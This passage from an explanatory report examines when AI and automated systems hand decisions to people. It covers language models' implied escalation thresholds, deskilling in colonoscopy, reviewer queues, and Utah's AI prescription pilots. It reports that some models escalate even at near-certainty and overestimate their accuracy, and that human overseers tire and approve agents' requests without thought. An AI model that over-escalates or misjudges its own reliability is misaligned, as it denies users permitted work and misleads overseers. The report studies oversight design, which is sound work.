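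If such a rule stops sending cases to a tired expert, it receives no evidence that the expert has recovered and may never resume, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case occasionally to check. They also warn that employers could use the records to monitor staff. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how human accuracy falls as the system sends more cases, which means a higher threshold can lower the h that justified it.

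### The thresholds language models already have

Often nobody sets a threshold for an AI agent, and the language model decides whether to act or ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds implied by the behavior of eight models. The four main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate.

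The prompt usually included an indication of accuracy, such as a statement that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied this figure to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

| Model | Implied threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
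| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if the signal indicated complete certainty. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

These prompts included no costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. Under the basic rule, a threshold of 56 percent would suit mistakes that cost about 2.3 times as much as a review, and one of 92 percent would suit mistakes that cost 12.5 times as much. But a company that replaces one model with another risks changing its threshold without noticing.

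The researchers then removed the signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 percent), the model overestimated its accuracy. Averages can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80 percent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. The individual figures are rough because the estimates were inferred indirectly and several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the signal rose.

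In another test, some prompts described a wrong answer as four times as bad as escalating. With that ratio, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75 percent. The table shows how often two models' choices matched this threshold.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
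| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen only when it also reasoned at length before choosing. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, did much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that took the accuracy from the signal, worked out the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly 98 to 100 percent of the time, including on the film task, which was not in its training examples. Without the signal, its score on the hotel and loan tasks fell to about 84 percent. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it used a made-up accuracy, typically between 75 and 85 percent. When a mistake cost four times as much as a review, it was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time.

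Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to apply the formula, which ordinary software can do in one line, but the model still had no reliable value of p to use. A designer who can supply a calibrated estimate should usually put the comparison in code outside the model, where anyone can read and change the threshold. If the model has to make the choice, the designer should remeasure its threshold after every upgrade.

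### Deciding when to hand over during a task

The system has so far decided only once per case whether to hand over. But an agent writing software or a robot crossing a ward can hand over at any moment, and it gathers more evidence as it works. Deciding when to stop gathering evidence and commit is known in mathematics as an *optimal stopping* problem.

Waiting can be better than acting or escalating now. In the running example, p is 0.90, so acting has an expected cost of $100 and escalating costs $80. Suppose a laboratory result is due in an hour, and waiting for it costs $5. The result has an 80 percent chance of raising p to 0.99 and a 20 percent chance of lowering it to 0.54. If p rises, the program acts, at an expected cost of $10. If p falls, it escalates, at a cost of $80. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $5 + 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $80 = $29. Waiting helps because the program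 can choose differently in each case, even though the average p is still 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90. It is worthwhile as long as the delay itself costs less than $56.

Shaikh applies this to a small language model that can hand a task to a stronger one partway through an answer. At the last step, the threshold is the formula given earlier, with the stronger model's accuracy as h. Before that, a simple rule compares handing over now with finishing alone:

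threshold = h − (cost of handing over)/c_w + (steps left × cost per step)/c_w

The simple rule ignores the chance to learn more and decide later. In a 40-step simulation, the small model started with a 60 percent chance of success, and the stronger model succeeded 90 percent of the time. The penalty for handing over was 0.15 times the penalty for a mistake, and the penalty for each step was 0.002 times the penalty for a mistake. The simple rule set a first threshold of 0.828, so the small model handed over 62 percent of the tasks after a single step.

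The best rule works backward from the last step, where the system chooses whichever of acting and escalating has the lower expected loss. At each earlier step, it compares the loss from escalating now with the average loss from continuing and making the best choices later. In the simulation, this gave a threshold that started at about 0.02, rose to 0.08 and jumped to 0.75 at the last step. The system escalated 40 percent of tasks instead of 68 percent, and its accuracy was 96.0 percent instead of 93.4 percent. The best threshold does not always follow this pattern. When the penalty for each step was ten times as large, it started near 1, fell to about 0.20 and then rose again.

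On the 257 programming tasks, Shaikh tried only a constant threshold. Handing over partway through reached 75 percent accuracy with 30 percent less computing than waiting for the small model to finish. The result comes from one pair of models and one set of problems.

Confident errors undermine any escalation schedule. When Shaikh made 30 percent of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent and the escalation rate fell from 47 to 37 percent. A drop in escalations may therefore mean that the system is detecting fewer of its mistakes.

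Unlike a stronger model, which can take over at any moment, a person needs time to understand the situation. In a moving vehicle or a fast market, the longer the system waits, the less time the person has to do this, so h falls as the task goes on. The best moment to escalate may therefore come while the system is still fairly confident.

### Costs that resist pricing

The formulas require a value for c_w, and many people will refuse to put a price on a death. Franc and colleagues note that costs are hard to set when mistakes and reviews are measured in different units, such as lives and staff hours.

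The exact cost assigned to a mistake has little effect on the threshold once that cost is large. With h = 0.97 and $50 for review and delay, the threshold is 0.92 if a mistake costs $1,000, 0.965 if it costs $10,000 and 0.9695 if it costs $100,000. At $10 million it is still just under 0.97. For very serious mistakes, the rule is effectively to let whoever is more likely to be right decide. Even an infinite cost wouldn't mean always asking a person, because people also make fatal mistakes.

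When delay can also kill, its harm should be measured in the same unit as the harm from a wrong renewal, so the calculation does not need to put a price on a life. If waiting for a physician carries a 2 percent chance of the same death that a wrong renewal would cause, d is 0.02 × c_w and the threshold is 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95, ignoring the small cost of the review.

A designer can also set a limit instead of specifying costs, which *MOBA* (2019) observes are often hard to obtain information about. Franc and colleagues describe two kinds of limit. Under a limit on errors, the system keeps as many cases as possible while holding the error rate among them below a target. The certified thresholds in the previous section do this with a statistical guarantee. Under a limit on coverage, the system must keep a fixed share of cases and make as few errors as possible on them.

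Franc and colleagues prove that either kind of limit, like a price, leads to a cut-off on expected loss. Every limit therefore implies a price, which is worth calculating as a check. If a target leads to a threshold of 0.995 and a review costs $40, the basic rule gives an implied cost of 40/0.005, or $8,000 per mistake. That may be reasonable for a billing error, but it is far too low for a mistake that could kill someone.

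Error limits of this kind apply only to the cases the system keeps. With the confidence bands in the earlier table, a hospital could meet a 2 percent limit by letting the system keep only the top band. People would then handle the bottom band, where they are wrong 37 percent of the time. The hospital should also set a limit on total errors, including those people make.

Hard stops need neither a price nor a value of p, so they remain available when a designer cannot settle on either.

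Systemic losses need a different kind of limit, because the formulas treat each mistake as separate. A trading firm may survive 1,000 bad orders spread over a year but fail if they all arrive in one morning. A threshold on each order would not have limited Knight Capital's total losses, but a cap on the firm's overall position could have, if the router had halted when it reached the cap.

When nobody can estimate the probabilities, a designer can use a *worst-case rule* and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If a system is about to delete a database, the worst outcome of going ahead is permanent loss and the worst outcome of holding is a delay, so it should hold. The rule doesn't help with the patient on a blood thinner, because the patient could die if the prescription is wrongly renewed or wrongly refused.

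A milder version applies the caution to p, the probability that the system is right. Suppose an audit finds that the system was right in 95 of 100 similar cases. The estimate of 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.92, so the system would act. But with only 100 cases, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.90, and a cautious designer would have the system keep escalating. If a larger audit found 950 right out of 1,000, the low end of the plausible range would be about 0.94, which is above the threshold, and the system could start to decide these cases alone.

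## Preparing the people who take over

In the threshold formula, a person's accuracy, h, and the loss from waiting for an answer, d, are fixed, but both can get worse. A reviewer who has watched a dependable system for months may be out of practice when it hands back control, and a reviewer with a long queue will answer late.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described the loss of practice in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argues that designers see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They leave the operator the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody planned as a job. The operator must check that the automation is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't.

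An operator who takes over needs the manual skill to steady the process and the knowledge to find the fault. Manual skill fades without use, and people learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results, so an operator who only watches gets little practice at either. Yet automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, when taking over requires more skill than running the plant normally did. Staff who once ran the plant by hand may cope for years on what they learned, but their successors will not have that experience.

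Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cites research in which even motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that giving the job to someone less skilled doesn't help, because they would not know what to look for. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

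Referral can have a similar effect. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's remark that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. A physician who receives only doubtful renewals no longer sees the routine ones that show what normal looks like.

The argument would fail if something else, such as a simulator or regular manual work, could replace everyday practice. Both cost money, and a business case that counts only the labor saved by automation will leave out that expense.

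### Losing track, deferring and tuning out

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the drop in performance when a person stops doing a task and only supervises it. The supervisor loses track of the situation and has to work out what is happening before acting. In one realistic simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a tool that identified aircraft on conflicting paths several minutes ahead. When the tool failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they handled the traffic manually.

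*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. In a flight simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not do this on such an alert alone. Training does not reliably remove the bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

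*Alarm fatigue* sets in when people receive so many alerts that they stop giving each one proper attention. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder from a records system with each additional reminder during a visit. Similarly, Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

These problems need different remedies. A person who has lost track of the situation needs time and a clear account of it, and a person who defers too readily needs evidence from outside the system. Alarm fatigue calls for fewer requests, because every unneeded escalation adds to the fatigue as well as taking time. In the earlier example of 150 referrals, the program would have been right on 110 of them. A physician who works through that list learns that agreeing with the program is correct nearly three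 times in four.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds disagreed. The flight control computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

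The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. According to the French accident investigator, the BEA, the cockpit had no clear display showing that the speed measurements disagreed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. Later the warning stopped because the measured speed was too low for the computers to treat as valid. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

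The crew could have flown this aircraft. The engines and control surfaces worked, and the speed readings recovered from the icing within about a minute. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a known nose angle and engine power. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control. But the two copilots took over without notice or a diagnosis, and they had never trained at high altitude for that procedure or for flying by hand. The BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying, including stalls at high altitude.

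### Does unaided skill fade?

The best-known measurement of how much skill people lose by working with automation comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the researchers could see how the same 19 doctors did without it. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

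In the three months before the software's introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after it, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations done without the software. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The cause is much less certain, because the study was observational. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload could explain the fall. He also doubts that doctors with an average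 of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

Another result of the study fits Osmani's explanation. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the original 28.4 percent, though that difference was not significant after adjustment. In randomized trials, such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the loss of skill cancelled the software's benefit, or something else lowered detection in both groups. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation and suggest that trials may have overstated the benefit by comparing the software with doctors whose skills it had already weakened.

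In a reply with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is unavailable or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues answer that they meant their study to generate hypotheses and that the field needs proper trials.

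Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so their rates can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

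| Doctors | Before the software | With it | Without it, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the software was removed. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip only while the software is in regular use, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), counts against that explanation. A hospital installed the software in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline, although three years of extra experience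 could have hidden a loss.

Experiments outside medicine have found that people who used AI help performed worse without it shortly afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had solved 12 problems with AI help did worse and skipped more problems than a control group once the help stopped. More people had dropped out of the control group, which may have inflated the gap in the first experiment. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. They chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several experiments of this kind and concludes that they do not establish lasting skill loss.

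People's performance with a system is a poor guide to their performance without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better at a game with AI help tended to do worse without it (ρ = −0.31, 97 people). To know whether staff can take over, employers have to test them with the system switched off.

### How many reviewers?

Even skilled reviewers are little use if cases reach them too late. Suppose a program handles 10,000 cases a day and escalates 6 percent of them, and a reviewer needs six minutes for each escalated case. The 600 escalated cases take 60 hours to review. Eight reviewers working eight-hour days supply 64 hours, so they are busy 94 percent of the time. That leaves each reviewer half an hour a day, which a lunch break would use up.

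Cases do not arrive at even intervals, so a queue forms whenever several come together. If they arrive at random and reviewers share one queue, the average wait is:

average wait = P(all reviewers are busy) / (cases the team can finish per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

The team can finish 80 cases an hour and 75 arrive, which leaves spare capacity of 5 cases an hour. Standard queueing theory gives a probability of 0.81 that all eight reviewers are busy. Dividing that by the spare capacity gives an average wait of 0.81/5 hours, or about 10 minutes. As arrivals approach 80 an hour, the spare capacity shrinks toward zero and the wait grows very quickly.

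| Share escalated | Reviewers busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 1.4 minutes |
| 5.5% | 86% | 3.2 minutes |
| 6% | 94% | 9.7 minutes |
| 6.3% | 98% | 46 minutes |

These are long-run averages in working time. They apply if review times vary widely around six minutes and unfinished cases carry over to the next day. A ninth reviewer would cut the wait at 6 percent from about 10 minutes to 2.

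If escalations double to 12 percent, 150 cases arrive each hour and the queue grows by 70 an hour. By the end of the day, 560 cases are waiting, which is seven hours' work for the whole team. If escalations double for just one hour, the extra 70 cases take 14 working hours to clear, because the team normally has room for only five more cases an hour. Ten reviewers would clear the same surge in two hours.

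The queue also affects the threshold. If each minute of waiting costs $1, a 10-minute wait gives a d of $10 and the earlier threshold of 0.92. A 46-minute wait lowers it to about 0.88, so the system should decide more cases alone. Each escalated case also delays the ones behind it, another reason to escalate less. But software should not lower the threshold automatically during a surge. The surge may have started because the system met conditions it cannot handle, in which case a lower threshold would let through the cases that most need stopping.

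The formula assumes that cases arrive independently. A network fault or a bad software update can make hundreds escalate together, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's requests, and no affordable team could answer them all at once. The designer therefore needs a fallback state that stays safe unattended until the queue clears. A prescription program, for example, could ask patients to request renewals a week before their pills run out, so that a day's backlog wouldn't leave anyone untreated.

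### What the recipient needs

A handover message should let someone who was thinking about something else make the decision. This is an invented example for a prescription program:

> Please decide by 4 p.m. whether to renew apixaban 5 mg. The patient's supply runs out tomorrow. The program stopped because a hospital prescribed 2.5 mg last week. It has no information about why the dose changed, and it has sent nothing to the pharmacy. The hospital's number is below. If you do not answer by 4 p.m., the request goes to the physician on call.

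The message gives the decision and its deadline, why the trigger fired, what the program has done so far, what information is missing, where to find it, and what happens if nobody answers. If the message read only "low confidence: please review", the physician would have to work all of this out in six minutes.

The example leaves out the program's own recommendation. A system usually escalates because its answer is doubtful, and a person who sees that answer first may lean toward it. Answering before seeing the recommendation helped people in research that Green cites, but not in the diagnosis trial described earlier. The AI in that trial was highly accurate, however, while a program is likely to be less accurate than usual on the cases it escalates. Hiding the recommendation until the physician has answered is therefore the safer choice for escalated cases, unless a trial on such cases shows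 otherwise.

When a machine is moving, the message has to be much shorter. The crew of Flight 447 needed to know that their airspeed readings were unreliable, that the rest of the aircraft was working, and which nose angle and power setting to hold.

The recipient also needs authority to refuse, to hold the case while seeking more information, and to suspend the whole class of cases if several show the same fault. If suspending it requires a manager's approval, the manager has to be on duty too. The recipient must also be able to tell when to use this authority. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that a law can guarantee the chance to intervene, but not that people keep that ability.

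As for time, the whole sequence has to fit before the harm occurs:

time to reach the person + time to understand + time to decide and act < time until harm

Designers tend to forget that people need time to understand the situation before they act. Bainbridge reported that process operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Drivers have only seconds, and the section on robots and vehicles gives measured times for them. If a person needs more time to take over than is available, the system must either ask earlier or use a fallback state that keeps the situation safe for longer.

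### Drills and manual practice

A takeover drill should start without warning and give staff only the incomplete information they would have during a real fault. The organizers should time how long staff take to gain control and check what they decide. In some drills, many requests should arrive at once, or the first recipient should fail to answer. A team that assumes it can run a process by hand within 15 minutes may discover during a drill that newer staff have never done so.

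Manual practice maintains the skills people need to take over. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits are easy to justify because only they can reveal a decline. The evidence for AI-off periods is weaker than it looks. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still carried out 47 percent of their examinations without it, and their unaided detection fell anyway. If the software caused that fall, working without it about half the time was not enough to prevent the decline. Practice may also need feedback, such as a second examiner reporting what the first one missed.

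### Does oversight wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and the user has to check them while trying to get work done. Users therefore approve requests without much thought. As they rely on the agent, they lose the skill they need to judge it. Developers may then train the next version on those approvals, which would reward agents for plans that are easy to skim and accept.

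The first part of the argument has good support, including the results from Anthropic's testers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers and describes shortcuts they took, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code is correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so the interviews show what some skilled users do but not how common it is. The claim about lost skill rests on the kind of evidence discussed above, which is suggestive but doesn't establish a lasting effect. The training loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a possibility.

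They propose about 20 remedies, mostly from earlier research on automation, and recommend using several together. They have not tested the combination, and the evidence for the individual remedies varies.

*Asking for fewer, larger decisions* has the most direct support. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual requests. However, Mitchell and colleagues note that developers often assume an agent will do what its plan says, so someone still has to compare the plan with the agent's actions.

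*Breaks and rotation* are meant to counter declines in performance during a shift, like the drop in the radiologists' accuracy over a morning. That drop is not evidence that a break restores performance. An organization can test this with little effort by comparing decisions made just before and just after breaks.

*Planted errors* are mistakes that the organization inserts to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's test used them and revealed a weakness that approval rates alone would have hidden. But planted errors use up capacity, and one extra case per reviewer per day would raise the average wait in the staffing example from about 10 minutes to about 13. Someone also has to make sure that any planted errors that reviewers miss never reach a patient or a live system.

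Watching reviewers' behavior, such as whether they spend less time on each case while approving just as many, can give an early warning. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Staff who know that the software times them can also leave a case open without reading it.

*Changing the job* means removing targets that reward fast approval and choosing overseers who do not benefit when the output passes. In the staffing example, a manager could in theory eliminate the queue by halving the review time to three minutes, but reviewers would then have less time to find the reason for each escalation, and h would probably fall.

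A harder objection to preparing people for this work is that machines may do the checking better. Anthropic's monitor blocked most of the dangerous commands that the testers let through. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for anything that does not need judgment, but say that people must remain able to judge the rest. An organization that follows this advice should stop assigning routine approvals to its reviewers and use the time saved for the few decisions where they have relevant information that the machine lacks.

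## Healthcare: referring cases, renewing prescriptions and dosing insulin

The time available largely determines what an automated system can do when it stops making decisions itself. A doubtful scan can usually wait until a radiologist is free, and a prescription request can wait until the patient's pills run out. An insulin pump that loses its glucose readings must act within minutes, even if its owner is asleep.

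### Reading scans

In 2023, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google published CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), an early medical use of learning to defer that works on top of an existing AI model. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis, but not the image. It finds the score ranges where clinicians were right more often than the AI, then refers new cases in those ranges to clinicians and leaves the rest to the AI.

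CoDoC produced 25 percent fewer false alarms on past mammograms from the UK while missing the same number of cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by 66 percent. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram and a further review settles disagreements. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5 to 15 percent with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These were simulations on stored records. The radiologists had made their decisions while reading every scan, and they might do better or worse if they read only the referred ones.

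Sweden's MASAI trial tested a more cautious arrangement on about 106,000 women. Commercial AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. A radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back.

The trial's final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screen and the next one due. These include cancers that the screen missed and cancers that grew later.

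| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse, and it did. The radiologists also saw the AI's scores and its marks on suspicious areas, so the extra cancers they found may be due more to those marks than to how the software allocated readers. Because someone read every scan, the trial can't show what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring ones.

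ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European approval since 2022 to issue final reports on chest X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence. It sends all others to a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran it on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals and compared its output with the judgment of specialist radiologists. ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding.

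ChestLink missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, which is under 1 percent, but those 10 made up nearly 8 percent of the 130 X-rays it cleared. A hospital needs both figures, because no radiologist would look at those 130. The hospitals' original reports had described far more of the abnormal X-rays as normal, 28 percent overall and 6.5 percent of the critical ones. Some of those omissions were probably deliberate, since a radiologist who knows why a patient came in may leave out a harmless old scar. On this evidence, the software clears normal X-rays cautiously, which limits its benefit, because it would have taken over only about one X-ray in 12.

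### How the Utah program handles a request

Doctronic's program in Utah starts by checking the patient's identity and a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. It then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of medicines prescribed and dispensed. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it recommends one. After a limited number of refills, the patient must see a clinician before getting more.

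In addition to the triggers described earlier, the program must refer a case if it finds conflicting information or signs of a possible complication from the drug. This requirement is in Part 3B of the proposal attached to the agreement, which the Utah Department of Commerce published. The program also labels each renewal as coming from an AI system to help pharmacists decide when to step in.

Part 3C attaches a set of measures to each of the three phases of physician review:

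| Phase | Renewals that physicians check | When | What Doctronic must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | Approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | 5 to 10 percent each month | Afterwards | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

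In phase 3, the company must also analyze the escalated cases every quarter. The agreement requires benchmarks for all these measures but does not specify what rate of agreement the program must reach before it moves on.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10 percent sample of cases in the second phase. But the agreement requires every case to be checked, and the state's published list of contract changes does not mention a reduction.

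### Whether the 250 reviews apply to each type of drug

Sources also disagree about the first phase. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes physician review for the first 250 patients, as the signed agreement does. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class.

The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, once the program has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

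The change makes the first phase much more useful. Under the old rule, blood pressure pills could have made up most of the 250 reviewed renewals, and the program could then have begun renewing blood thinners on its own after physicians had checked only a handful of blood thinner renewals. The approved list has at least nine classes of drugs, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and women's health. If each class counts as a group, the whole list will need at least 2,250 renewals under full review. A later section covers how much 250 reviewed cases can prove.

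Doctronic was still in phase 1 about seven months after its January 2026 launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. A physician was still approving every renewal at that point, although news reports often call the program autonomous. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the state has to decide whether to extend it.

### Legion Health's hard stops

Utah's second prescription pilot is narrower. Legion Health's program renews psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants, for patients whose treatment is already established. It may not renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or antipsychotics. A fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists the reasons for sending a patient to a clinician immediately: suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy, or a request for a person.

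These are better triggers than Doctronic's "clinical complexity" because a clinician can write a question for each one and an auditor can check whether the program asked it. They still depend on the patient's answers. Mania is hard to detect this way because manic people often feel unusually well and may not report anything wrong.

For Legion's program to pass, physicians must also agree with it on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and on more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

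An agreement rate treats all disagreements alike, so a needless referral counts as much as a missed suicide risk. The state's newer pilots address this by counting dangerous failures separately. Nolla Health's program, which diagnoses and treats mild acne, needs at least 95 percent agreement and no missed hard stops before it can move to lighter review. In the program's first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription. After a severe adverse event, the program returns to full physician review. Doctronic's three phases include no automatic return of this kind, although the state can modify or cancel its agreement with Doctronic.

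### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's program immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the program. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a physician should adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without this review, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

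The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical specialists had reviewed the proposal before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal, so the program already met the normal standard of care. That is a good answer for phase 1, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when physicians will see a renewal only after the program has issued it.

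The board also compared the program with an ideal refill rather than with ordinary practice. The state's AI office later pointed out that, in ordinary practice, a covering physician often works through a queue of requests with little review of each patient's recent results. It is unclear whether the program is safer or more dangerous than that, and the pilot has no comparison group that could settle the question.

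In response to the criticism, the state set up a joint working group with the board and added technical and clinical vetting by outside evaluators for future proposals. Stevens (2026) reported the arrangement in October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

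### What the results show

Fierce Healthcare reported results from the first five months that allow a rough breakdown of every 100 requests. The breakdown assumes that the physicians' verdicts on clinical escalations apply to all requests that the program did not recommend for renewal.

| Program's decision | First physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
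| Do not renew | Agreed | 19 |
| Do not renew | Overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the program about 85 percent of the time overall, and 91 percent of the time when it recommended renewal. The company's public figure of 97 percent is the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one considered appropriate.

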